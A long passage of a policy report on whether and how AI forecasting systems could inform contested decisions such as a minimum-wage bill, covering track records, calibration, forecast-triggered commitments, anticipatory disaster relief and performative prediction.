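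Most of that lead came from a few races that probably moved together. The superforecasters gave the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan higher odds than Polymarket did, and all four won. Iowa alone, where they gave the Democrat 52% and Polymarket gave 43%, accounts for about two-fifths of the lead. The record would look much the same if they had simply been a little more optimistic about Democrats everywhere in a good year for the party. Good Judgment also did the scoring itself, although anyone can check election results.

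If the opponent suspects only that events the system forecasts at 70% happen 65% of the time, reaching 94% takes nearly 900 independent forecasts instead of 60. The company should ask skeptics how large a bias they suspect, because a record that refutes gross bias may be only weak evidence against mild bias.

The record also has to be complete. Suppose a slanted system gives 84 events a 70% chance each, and half of them happen. If the company deletes 24 of the 42 misses, it is left with 42 hits in 60 forecasts, the 70% rate expected of a sound system. No number of good results should persuade an opponent who thinks such deletion is likely, so the evidence must include the independent registry's count of deposited forecasts. Even a complete record may not persuade everyone, since partisans can discount accuracy they have seen for themselves.

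Companies replace AI models often, which creates a problem that human forecasters mostly don't have. By the time release 4.2 of a company's system has 60 resolved forecasts, the company may be selling release 6. Running the new release on the old questions would be a backtest, which can leak the answers. It is better to keep running the old release on new questions for a while, alongside the new one. If the two usually agree, and the new one scores at least as well where they differ, the old record is some evidence for the new release. The company should still show each release's scores separately.

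### From short questions to ten-year effects

The bill's supporters and opponents also want to know whether restaurants will have replaced cashiers with screens by 2038, and whether higher pay will have reduced poverty. Success on short-term questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can answer these. Even the December 2028 question resolves nearly two years after the company registers its forecast, while Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within months.

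Short-term and long-term forecasting require different habits. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a three-month forecast, but over ten years, the changes that a status-quo forecaster ignores may decide the outcome.

A good average can also hide poor forecasts on one kind of question. Suppose a system has made 1,000 short-term forecasts of 70%, and 700 of the events happened. It has also made 20 long-term forecasts of 70%, and only 10 of those events happened. Together, 710 of 1,020 events happened, or 69.6%, which looks nearly perfect. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a similar pattern in about a million resolved questions from four human forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally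 matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Top forecasters with excellent records on elections and interest rates did badly at forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September.

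The easiest of several partial answers is to publish results separately for each length of forecast and each subject, with the number of questions in each group. If the company has 400 resolved forecasts of less than a year and none longer than three years, the results it shows legislators should list the longer group with a count of zero.

The company can also break a ten-year forecast into claims it can test sooner. If it expects restaurants to automate slowly, it can forecast how many will have ordering screens in 2029, how much menu prices will rise and how many workers will leave their jobs each year. Failure of those forecasts would cast serious doubt on the ten-year one, but success would make it only somewhat more credible, because a slow change could still speed up after 2030.

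Researchers are testing how well skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to forecasting a policy's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new benchmark of conditional questions, a type that AI systems handled poorly about a year earlier. It is also using Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a saved game many times with only one decision changed, then score causal forecasts against the results. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting should be different in the real world. That assumption is untested, and a game has fixed rules that a state's economy lacks.

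Alexander reports a way to extend the remedy of forecasting separately for strong and weak economies to the real world, using many background conditions instead of one. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which no team of people would work through. At the $8 Alexander paid for a single forecast, a system could forecast every combination for about $8,200, or twice that to cover both versions of the law. At least one company already tries something like this, but no study shows how well it works.

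### The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, has estimated the cost of bills for the US Congress since 1975 and has the kind of long public record the company would like. CBO regularly compares its past projections with what happened and publishes the errors, some of which are large. In May 2022 it projected a federal deficit of about $1.0 trillion for fiscal 2023, but the actual deficit was about $1.7 trillion. Much of the error came from revenue, which was $4.4 trillion instead of the projected $4.9 trillion.

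The best-known error by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) concerns the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. In 2010 the CBO expected about 21 million people to have insurance through the law's new marketplaces in 2016, but only about 10 million did. In March 2017, as the agency was preparing its estimate for a Republican bill to replace the law, White House spokesman Sean Spicer cited its record to argue that people shouldn't look to it for accuracy. Days later, the CBO estimated that the bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. The bill failed in the Senate, so nobody can check that forecast.

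Democrats have attacked the CBO over the minimum wage. In *The Effects of a Minimum-Wage Increase on Employment and Family Income* (2014), the agency estimated that raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $10.10 would reduce employment by about 500,000 jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. It gave a two-thirds chance that the job loss would be between very slight and one million. Obama's economic advisers replied that the jobs estimate was out of line with most economists' views. In 2021 the agency estimated that a $15 minimum would reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs and add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, and Senator Bernie Sanders objected to the deficit figure. Congress did not pass either increase.

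Republicans renewed their attacks in 2025, when the CBO estimated that President Trump's tax and spending bill would add trillions of dollars to deficits. Its estimate for the final version was $3.4 trillion over ten years. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, accused the agency's staff of favoring Democrats, although its director, Phillip Swagel, had served in the Treasury under President George W. Bush.

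Publishing errors clearly doesn't prevent accusations of bias, and critics can use those errors as evidence. Spicer cited a miss that the agency's own figures made easy to find. Scored forecasts also rarely settle the dispute at hand, because many of the most contested estimates concern bills that fail or that Congress changes after the warning.

Yet both parties keep using the CBO's estimates. Republicans cited its estimate that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs, and Democrats cited its deficit and insurance figures against Trump's bill. A politician who attacked the agency last year can quote it this year, partly because it is known to have annoyed the other side too. A private company can copy the CBO's reviews of its past errors, and over time it might earn a reputation for displeasing both parties, but it can't expect the formal role that Congress's budget rules give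 the CBO's estimates.

### Show readers what the number means

Even readers who trust the record can misread a forecast. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*. In the first week of April 2022, just before the first round of the French presidential election, they showed 2,934 voters none, some or all of three versions of the same forecast from *The Economist*. One version gave each candidate's projected share of the vote, another gave the probability of reaching the second round, and the third put that probability into words.

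The voters then guessed each candidate's share of the first-round vote. Those who saw projected vote shares guessed more accurately, while those who saw probabilities guessed less accurately. For Emmanuel Macron, the probability alone raised the average guess by nearly 5 percentage points, and the projected share alone lowered it by about as much. Voters already tended to overestimate the shares, so the probability pushed their guesses further from the truth. When they saw both, the effects roughly cancelled out. The verbal version made little difference.

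Seeing probabilities did help voters name the two candidates who would reach the second round, and those who saw both probabilities and vote shares did best. Each format helped voters judge the quantity it showed. The effects varied little with voters' trust in experts, so a company can't count on more trusting readers to avoid the mistake.

In the wage dispute, a hurried reader might take "30%" to mean that 30% of restaurant jobs will disappear. The company can make that misreading less likely by publishing the expected change in jobs next to the probability. The figures below are invented, but they are consistent with the system's two forecasts if the possible outcomes follow a bell curve.

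| | If the bill passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that employment falls by 2% or more | 30% | 20% |
| Expected change, December 2027 to December 2028 | −1.0% | −0.4% |
| Range with an 80% chance of containing the result | −3.4% to +1.4% | −2.8% to +2.0% |

In a state with 286,100 restaurant and bar jobs, the two expected changes differ by about 1,700 jobs. That number is easier to weigh against a raise than a gap between two probabilities is, and it is less alarming than the 30%. The ranges overlap so much that a single year's job count can't show which forecast was right, and the company should say so next to the table.

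Publishing ranges seems unlikely to lose the company much support. Christensen gave some participants one prediction from nonpartisan experts and others two conflicting ones, such as different unemployment rates after a rise in the minimum wage. The spread of the predictions had no detectable effect, even when measured in other ways, although in theory wider disagreement should make predictions less persuasive and cautious people less willing to back the policy. Less educated people, who are more exposed to the minimum wage, seemed to support the raise less as the spread grew, but the sample was too small to be sure.

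The same result suggests that ranges alone may not make readers cautious. Readers who pay little attention to the range may remember only the −1.0%, just as many headlines in 2014 reported the CBO's 500,000-job estimate without its range. The company can state the uncertainty in a separate sentence, such as "Restaurant jobs could easily grow even if the bill passes."

So that readers can judge the track record, its public page should open with how many forecasts the company has registered, how many have resolved, how many the arbiter has voided and roughly how many independent groups the forecasts form. Bright Line Watch's archive of AI forecasts lets readers search the reasoning and filter questions by time horizon and outcome, so an opponent could quickly find the misses.

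The page should also compare the system with a simple baseline. A market price is the obvious one where it exists, as ForecastBench's critics showed. For restaurant jobs, the company could use the share of past years in which employment fell by 2% or more. If that share is 20% and the system can't beat a forecaster who always answers 20%, its record gives legislators no reason to consult it.

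## Commit in advance to act on the forecast or the outcome

Even a sound forecast may lead to no action. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) recounts that southern Somalia had 11 months of early warning before its 2011 famine. Nobody had agreed beforehand what a warning would oblige them to do, and for several of those months donors had met only 47% of the appeal for aid. Within two months of the declaration of famine, they had given more than the full original request, but by then the need had nearly doubled.

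A forecast-contingent commitment is a promise to act in a stated way if a forecast, or the outcome it predicts, passes a threshold. In the wage dispute, the legislature could promise relief money to restaurants if the system's forecast probability of a 2% fall goes above a set level. The money could arrive in January 2028, before any jobs are lost, but people who dislike the spending will attack the forecast. The legislature could instead promise to suspend the rise to $16 if the 2% fall happens. Nobody would have to trust the company, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the count, but the legislature wouldn't know the result until a year after the first raise took effect.

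### A deal that both camps can sign

Suppose the bill suspends the July 2029 rise to $16 if restaurant and bar employment is at least 2% lower in December 2028 than a year earlier. Supporters put the chance of that fall at 20%, so they think the rise will probably go ahead. Opponents put it at 60%, so they think the rise will probably be suspended. Both sides can expect to get their way only because they disagree about how likely the fall in employment is.

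The alternative is an ordinary political fight over the $16. Supporters do better with the deal unless they think they would win that fight more than 80% of the time, and opponents do better with it unless they think supporters would win less than 40% of the time. If both camps put the supporters' chance of winning between 40% and 80%, they should sign. That range is 40 points wide because their forecasts differ by 40 points, and it would disappear if they agreed about jobs.

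This assumes that each camp cares only about whether the rise happens. Supporters who would want $16 even if it eliminated 2% of restaurant jobs give something up by agreeing, and people who oppose minimum wages on principle gain little from a fair test. The deal suits people whose stated worry about jobs is their actual worry. It also discourages exaggeration. Opponents who announce 60% but privately believe 30% would expect the rise to go ahead 70% of the time, so they might prefer to fight it instead. Refusing the deal doesn't prove that they were exaggerating, though, because they may doubt that the next legislature would honor it.

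A recession can also cause the 2% fall, and the system's forecasts of 20% and 30% imply that about two-thirds of suspensions would follow falls that would have happened without the law. Some supporters may accept that, since a slump is a bad time to raise labor costs. The camps could instead use the comparison with six other states, which comes closer to measuring the law's effect but is noisier and easier to dispute.

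The deal also needs its own deadline. Under the registered question, missing data can arrive as late as the end of 2029, but the raise is due in July of that year, so the bill has to state what happens if there is no usable count by June.

California's 2016 law setting a path to a $15 minimum wage let the governor pause a scheduled increase if jobs and retail sales had fallen or if the state was heading for a large budget deficit. In 2020, after the pandemic had put millions of Californians out of work, Governor Gavin Newsom declined to pause the next increase, and the minimum for larger employers rose to $14 the following January. That may have been the right decision, but because the law made the pause optional, neither side could count on it.

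### When a forecast is worth acting on

Now suppose the legislature sets aside $10 million for payroll credits that would go to restaurants in January 2028. If employment falls by 2%, the state loses $40 million in unemployment benefits and missing taxes, and the credits would prevent that loss. These figures are invented. Paying costs *C* = $10 million whatever happens. Not paying costs nothing if employment holds up and *L* = $40 million if it falls, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the fall. Paying is cheaper when

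*p* > *C* / *L*

Here the threshold is 10/40, or 25%.

| Whose forecast | Chance of a 2% fall | Expected loss without relief | Cost of relief | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 20% | $8 million | $10 million | Don't pay |
| AI system | 30% | $12 million | $10 million | Pay |
| Opponents | 60% | $24 million | $10 million | Pay |

An ordinary conditional forecast is enough for this decision, because the state loses the $40 million whether the law or a recession caused the fall.

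A sensible threshold can produce many false alarms. At 30%, seven payments in ten go to restaurants that would have kept their workers anyway. Over ten such decisions, the state would spend $100 million and prevent three losses totaling $120 million, which leaves it $20 million better off. A legislator who hears about the seven wasted payments one at a time may conclude that the forecaster is useless. Successful relief also makes the warning look false, because the jobs survive.

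The camps should settle the details that determine the threshold before they see the forecast. *L* is the loss that the action prevents, which may be much less than the total loss. If the credits would save only half of the $40 million, the threshold rises to 10/20, or 50%, and the system's 30% forecast is too low to justify them. If the credits would save the full $40 million but each false alarm also costs $5 million in lost trust, the threshold becomes (10 + 5)/(40 + 5), or 33%. Calibration matters even under the original assumptions, because if events that the system puts at 30% happen only 20% of the time, each payment loses the state $2 million on average.

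Real warnings often have high false-alarm rates. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe an English and Welsh alert service for floods caused by heavy rain, in which flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories in the study areas. That 25% success rate would only break even in the wage example. British emergency responders said that if fewer than 70% of alerts proved correct, the only feasible action would be to raise awareness. In 1995 the Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people for fear of flooding, but the dikes held.

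### Floods, droughts and storms

Relief agencies have the most experience with acting on forecast triggers, a practice they call anticipatory action. In 2025 they acted on such triggers 146 times in 54 countries, releasing almost $120 million for 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

The Uganda Red Cross set its thresholds for a flood-prone region in 2015 without estimating losses in dollars. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes workshops in which disaster managers compared the costs of acting successfully, failing to act and acting in vain. Each estimated how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. They agreed on about half the time for three cheap measures: handing out water containers and purification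 tablets, digging drainage trenches around homes, and moving food to higher ground. At that rate, a measure pays for itself if it saves at least twice its cost when a flood comes. They dropped evacuation because about a quarter of them wouldn't accept even one false alarm.

The Red Cross also counted a warning as correct if the flood came while the measure still protected people, which was 30 days for the tablets and 90 for the trenches. A flood five days later than forecast would therefore count as a success, though a weather forecaster would call it a miss. The forecast first crossed the threshold in November 2015, and the region then reported flooding.

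*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) gives a fuller record of a scheme on the Jamuna river. Preparations begin when GloFAS, a global flood-forecasting system, gives a better than 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the flow will pass 100,000 cubic meters a second. Action begins when the national flood center forecasts five days ahead that the water will rise 0.85 meters above the government's danger level. Local people had told the planners they leave home when the water covers the floor, at about one meter above that level. The planners set the trigger lower because the center's forecasts are typically off by 15 to 30 centimeters.

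Hassan applied both thresholds to the records since 1987.

| | National threshold reached | National threshold not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day warning | 1988, 2019 | 1995, 2003, 2004 |
| No ten-day warning | 2013, 2016, 2017 | All other years |

Three of the five ten-day warnings would have been false alarms, and the warnings would have missed three of the five major floods. The river still passed the ordinary danger level in the false-alarm years, so the preparations might have had some use. With only five warnings and five major floods, the long-run rates could be quite different.

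The scheme worked in 2020. On July 4, forecasters predicted severe flooding, and the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) released money within four hours. More than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water reached life-threatening levels.

CERF (2025) put $5.2 million into that response and has paid out $147 million under such schemes since 2020, about half of it for droughts. It designs them for shocks that occur roughly every three to five years. With about 20 schemes in operation in 2025, one would expect four to seven activations that year, and there were eight. Two of those were for Hurricane Melissa, and one busy year doesn't prove that the thresholds are too low, but anyone who runs a trigger should compare expected and actual activations every year. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies may require a more thorough analysis of the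 trigger before renewing a simplified plan that has triggered in consecutive years for the same area (IFRC, 2022).

Droughts allow more time to act but require a longer forecast. In mid-2026 the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) had $60 million arranged in advance for the coming El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others, and had already paid out $17.4 million, according to its *El Niño 2026–2027* (2026). Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe how southern African farmers planted less land because of a drought forecast for the 1998 El Niño, but the drought never came. The public backlash showed that many people had mistaken a raised probability for a definite prediction.

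Officials don't always follow their own thresholds. Mozambique's Red Cross had agreed to act if forecasters, 72 hours ahead, expected a storm to make landfall with winds of 120 km/h. In December 2020 the forecast for the storm Chalane was 117 km/h. The national weather service warned that the storm could strengthen quickly, and the Red Cross and its partners decided to act. Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’* reports that the damage was lighter than forecast. Weeks later a stronger cyclone, Eloise, threatened the same districts, and the 1,500 households that had received aid used it to prepare again. The writers, who worked for the Red Cross movement, thought the decision had been worth it. Everyone involved wanted to protect the same people, but in the wage dispute, an official who could act at 23% or decline to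 act at 27% would face lobbying from both camps before every decision.

The Philippines' typhoon scheme combines the two kinds of trigger. It aims to release money on a forecast at least 72 hours before landfall. If the forecast hasn't met the threshold by then, OCHA's rules allow a second trigger when the state weather bureau reports sustained winds of 185 km/h. A September 2025 law also lets the national and local governments spend public money before a disaster strikes, which the United Nations calls a world first. The wage bill could also use both triggers, paying part of the relief on the forecast and the rest when the job count confirms a fall.

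### Triggers that use AI forecasts

Commitments that depend on an AI forecast already exist for floods. In 2024 the charity GiveDirectly promised to send cash to people in Kogi State, Nigeria, if Google's AI flood forecasts showed that 20% of their community's area would flood. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) reports that it sent $105 each to more than 4,600 people and that all 53 communities in the program flooded that October.

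About 1,400 of those people got their money on October 24, three days after the flood peaked, because staff had paused payments to check identities. An automatic trigger can't prevent administrative delays like this one. GiveDirectly also compared the forecasts every day with what residents saw, and it credits residents with catching early floods that the AI might have missed. Because every community flooded that season, the results can't be used to estimate how often the trigger would give a false alarm.

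The International Rescue Committee built Google's forecasts into the trigger for cash to 3,000 households in Adamawa, another Nigerian state, according to Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments*. A UN scheme in the same state also uses them. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025) lists both GloFAS and Google's Flood Hub as sources for the scheme's thresholds. The scheme released $7 million in September 2025. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) attributes the decision to a GloFAS forecast of at least 3,132 cubic meters a second on the Benue River within five days. GloFAS runs rainfall forecasts through a model of the world's rivers, so Google's AI forecast was part of the rules but may not have triggered the release. Nigeria's own agencies confirmed the flood forecasts, as Anticipation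 Hub (2025) reported at the time, and the flood came.

These schemes are likely to use more AI. In June 2026 the UK's Foreign Office and Met Office announced a joint project on AI weather forecasting for countries at risk from extreme weather (Hunt, 2026, *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks*).

No legislature appears to have tied a tax, a wage or a budget to an LLM's forecast. Rules for acting on a flood forecast are easier to agree on because hardly anyone wants a flood, the outcome is known within days, and a gauge measures it.

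### A carbon tax tied to temperature

The best-known proposal for an outcome trigger in a polarized dispute came from Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph and a critic of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 2007 he suggested a carbon tax tied to the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the lower atmosphere above the tropics. The rate in dollars per ton would be 20 times the three-year average temperature, measured by satellite in degrees Celsius above a baseline.

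Econlib quotes the starting rate as $4.70, which corresponds to a reading of 0.235°C. The IPCC's projections implied warming of 0.2°C to 1.2°C per decade in that part of the atmosphere. Multiplying by 20 gives an increase of $4 to $24 a ton per decade, the range McKitrick gave in *Let policy follow science*. Both sides could accept the tax because "everybody will expect to get the policy they think best", according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *Why Not Tie A Carbon Tax To Temperature?* (2013). Skeptics would expect the tax to stay low or even fall, and people who feared rapid warming would expect it to climb.

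No government adopted the tax. *The T3 Tax* (2007), a post on Climate Audit, a blog popular with skeptics, praised the idea for calling everyone's bluff but saw almost no chance of it becoming law. The Register (2013), also sympathetic, reported that the idea alarmed some of the audience when McKitrick presented it at the House of Lords. Even the foreword to McKitrick's *An Evidence-Based Approach To Pricing CO2 Emissions* concedes that the case depends on making the tax virtually the only climate policy, which no government seemed willing to do.

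A more basic problem with the proposal is that a tax that follows measured temperature will always lag behind the damage, because much of the warming from today's emissions comes years or decades later. People who fear irreversible harm could reject the tax even if they expect it to rise, because the increase would come too late.

The temperature also doesn't show what caused the warming. The tropical troposphere warms whenever the surface below it does, whatever the reason, so the tax would rise even if the sun were responsible for climate change. Climate Audit expected the tax to have a negligible effect in that case. The wage deal has the same flaw, since a recession could stop the raise.

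The multiplier of 20 matters as much as the temperature. McKitrick's op-ed gives the starting rate per ton of carbon, and a ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide. After a decade of warming at the top of the projected range, the tax would be about $29 per ton of carbon, or less than $8 per ton of carbon dioxide. People who agree on the satellite readings could still disagree about whether the multiplier should be 20 or 200.

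The temperature readings were also disputed. McKitrick's formula averages the records of two research groups, one at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and one at the company Remote Sensing Systems. In 2015 the Alabama group, whose leaders are well-known skeptics, revised its record and reduced the global warming trend it showed. Over the next two years, Remote Sensing Systems made revisions that increased the trend in its record. Both groups gave technical reasons. If the tax had existed, each revision would have changed the total owed by a large amount.

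### Budgets that depend on a forecast

Governments have tied much larger sums to forecasts of their own revenue. In 2014 Oklahoma passed a law to cut its top income tax rate from 5.25% to 5% once official forecasts showed enough revenue growth. That December, while oil prices were falling, a board chaired by the governor certified that the forecast met the condition. The cut took effect in January 2016, and lawmakers spent that spring trying to close a $1.3 billion budget gap. In 2017 they repealed the trigger for a further cut. A trigger based on taxes the state had already collected would have been slower, but it would have reflected the oil slump.

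When a rule depends on a forecast, governments have a reason to influence the forecaster. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official budget and growth forecasts from 33 countries with what happened and found them too optimistic on average. The bias was worse among the euro countries, whose rules limit deficits to 3% of national income. A finance ministry that expected to break the limit could forecast more growth instead of cutting spending. In Chile, which Frankel holds up as a model, independent expert panels set the key assumptions about the economy and the copper price.

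The UK gave the job to a separate body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), in 2010. In March 2025 the OBR's forecast showed Chancellor Rachel Reeves missing a self-imposed borrowing rule by £4.1 billion in 2029–30. Reeves announced welfare cuts and other measures that restored the previous margin of £9.9 billion almost exactly. That margin is small compared with the usual error in a five-year budget forecast, so a change in the OBR's assumptions that was mostly noise could have decided whether people lost benefits. A government can also avoid an independent forecast. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government turned down the OBR's offer of an updated forecast and announced £45 billion of tax cuts without one.

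### Agreement before the answer is known

These deals are possible partly because of their timing. In the Forethought essay, Finnveden uses "veil of ignorance" for people's tendency to support a new method until it gives an unwelcome answer. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing a society's rules before knowing their place in it. Finnveden presents the tendency as plausible but offers no data.

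Some evidence supports both halves of the argument. In Agranov and Detkova's experiments, people expected new evidence to bring others closer to their own view, which fits the claim about what people expect beforehand. An experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979 shows what happens afterwards. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't, and varied which research method went with which finding. Each camp rated whichever study agreed with it as better conducted.

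In 2011, according to Gallup, 54% of Republicans wanted to replace the Electoral College with a national popular vote. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election while losing the popular vote, 19% did. Other things changed in those five years, but a national popular vote was less attractive to Republicans after an election they would have lost under it.

None of this evidence tests whether people who signed beforehand stick to the deal after losing, but it does affect the order of steps in the wage dispute. If the camps see the system's 30% forecast first, supporters will resist a 25% threshold for relief more than opponents will, because both camps already know that the forecast would trigger it. The camps should therefore agree on the costs, the loss and the formula before unsealing the forecast.

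### How commitments fail

**Repeal.** One legislature can't bind the next. The December 2028 job count will reach members elected in November 2028, some of whom will have campaigned on the $16. The bill can make the suspension automatic, so that breaking the deal takes a public vote, but that isn't enough when the promised action hurts an organized group. A 1997 formula automatically cut what Medicare, the US health program for older people, paid doctors whenever spending ran over a target. Between 2003 and 2014 Congress passed 17 temporary measures to stop the cuts, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. The union and the restaurant association could each deposit $1 million with the arbiter and forfeit it if they lobby to break the deal, although a court might not enforce a promise not to lobby.

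**Convenient thresholds.** If the company's range of outcomes is right, there is a 50% chance that employment falls by at least 1%, a 30% chance that it falls by at least 2%, and a 14% chance that it falls by at least 3%. The choice between a 1% and a 3% threshold therefore largely determines whether the raise survives, and "a significant fall in jobs" could mean any of the three. The bill could instead use a sliding scale that takes 50 cents off the $16 for each 1% fall in employment, which gives $15 after a 2% fall and $14, meaning no raise, after a 4% fall. Neither side would then gain much from a small change to the scale.

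A sharp threshold gives people a reason to manipulate the data, because a small change in the count can decide the outcome. If employment were heading for a 1.9% fall, losing about 290 more jobs in a state the size of New Jersey would stop the raise. A restaurant chain could cause that by closing some branches for December or moving its delivery drivers to a contractor. Averaging over three months, checking the survey against unemployment insurance records and using a sliding scale would make manipulation harder.

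Governments can also interfere with the figures. After a debt restructuring in 2005, Argentina owed investors extra payments in years when growth passed a set rate. In 2014 it changed the base year of its national accounts and reported growth for 2013 just under that rate. The High Court in London ruled in 2023 that Argentina owed the investors about €1.3 billion. The wage deal relies on the Bureau of Labor Statistics. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, alleging without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The fallback in the wage record is also a Bureau count, so the camps may want a third source from outside the Bureau.

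**Pressure on the operator.** If $10 million depends on whether a forecast is above or below 25%, the company that runs the system becomes a target for lobbying, lawsuits and offers of business. A company with federal contracts also has to worry that the government could suspend its model under the GSA's new clause. The company could change the result without falsifying anything, just by finding a reason to run the system again. Even if the system's long-run average is 30%, about one in six 16-run averages would fall below 25% by chance. Using 100 runs would cut the standard error to 2 points and the chance of falling below 25% to less than 1%. At the $8 that Alexander paid for a forecast, 100 runs would cost $800.

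Outsiders can try to influence the system directly. Because it searches the web, a campaign could spend the weeks before the deadline publishing dozens of studies and news stories for it to find. The auditors should check the saved pages for signs of this.

It is safer not to depend on one operator, so the bill could name systems from three companies and use the middle forecast. If the forecasts were 28%, 30% and 34% and one company lowered its number to zero, the middle forecast would be at least 28%, and the relief would still go out. The auditors would still have to test each system for slant.

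## Handle forecasts that change what they predict

Relief triggered by a forecast can make that forecast wrong. Suppose the legislature chooses a cheaper package of payroll credits, which costs $5 million and halves the risk of a 2% fall in restaurant employment, from 30% to 15%. The fall would cause a $40 million loss, so halving its risk is worth at least $5 million when that risk is 25% or higher. The legislature therefore promises to pay for the credits if the company's forecast reaches 25%. The company publishes 30%, the state pays, and the risk drops to 15%. If the company foresees this and publishes 15% instead, the state pays nothing and the risk stays at 30%.

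Performativity is the effect of a published forecast on the outcome it predicts. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes it wrong, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it come true. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. One forecast can have both effects through different readers. A warning about restaurant job losses might lead legislators to fund relief and owners to put off hiring.

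### When people heed a warning

If the state pays the relief, there is an 85% chance that the fall won't happen. The chance would be the same if the company had been wrong and the risk had been 15% all along, so the job count can't show whether the relief worked or the company exaggerated.

A long record makes this worse. Suppose 40 states act on warnings of a 30% risk, and six of them see the fall. A reader who takes the warnings at face value would expect 12. This record is about 11 times as likely if the system doubles every risk as it is if the warnings were sound, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

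*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) uses epidemics as its example of a forecast that looks wrong because people acted on it. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic had about 28,600 reported cases. Part of the gap probably came from the aid and the changes in behavior that such warnings encouraged, and part from errors in the model, but we can't tell from the case count how much each contributed. The CDC had also published a second scenario, in which most patients got effective isolation and the epidemic nearly ended by January, but headlines mostly reported the 1.4 million figure.

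In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 Covid-19 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus. The country locked down a week later and had recorded roughly 40,000 deaths by the end of June. Critics have since cited the figure as a failed prediction, although the government and the public did act to slow the virus.

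### When a forecast looks like an attempt to steer

People who fear an outcome may think that whoever forecasts it is trying to bring it about. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy*, as saying that the only certain way to know where a person will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. On this view, prediction is a form of power because a forecaster who can influence events can make a forecast come true. Harford adds that it is not wholly reassuring for the world's most powerful companies to control highly accurate forecasting systems.

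The argument is strongest when the forecaster also makes the decision, as the bank does when it sets the borrower's interest rate. The company in the wage dispute can't make restaurants cut jobs, but its forecast can release $5 million to them. The restaurant association therefore gains from a forecast above 25%, and supporters of the bill could reasonably ask whether the association had influenced the forecast. The company's power would also grow with its credibility, because people would be more likely to act on its forecasts.

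Self-fulfilling forecasts can be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips and became a target that helped chipmakers, investors and governments plan together. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". But everyone in that industry wanted faster chips, while the two camps in a policy dispute want different things. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that forecasts made or amplified by AI could come true simply because decision-makers, markets or the public acted on them.

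### Do election forecasts change elections?

Markets can react to a published probability within minutes. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misinterpreted partial vote counts, and its live model briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, which they lost. During the error, odds on a Republican win rose above 50% on the betting market PredictIt, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) cites this as evidence that such forecasts have real influence.

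An experiment with 1,171 Americans mainly tested whether a high probability of victory keeps people from voting. Each player started with $15 and played five rounds. In every round, players joined one of two teams, saw a forecast of which team would win, and could pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Compared with a 50% forecast, voting was 3.4% lower when one team had a 70% chance of winning and 6.9% lower when it had a 90% chance. The projected share of the vote had no detectable effect.

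Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, responded that none of the evidence supported the claims and that the paper shouldn't have been published. Oleg Urminsky's objection was narrower. He and Lucy Shen had studied the same question and found no significant effect on people's intention to vote, even after combining four of their studies with 854 participants. Urminsky also pointed out that people misread probabilities most in lopsided races, where a great many people would have to stay home to change the result.

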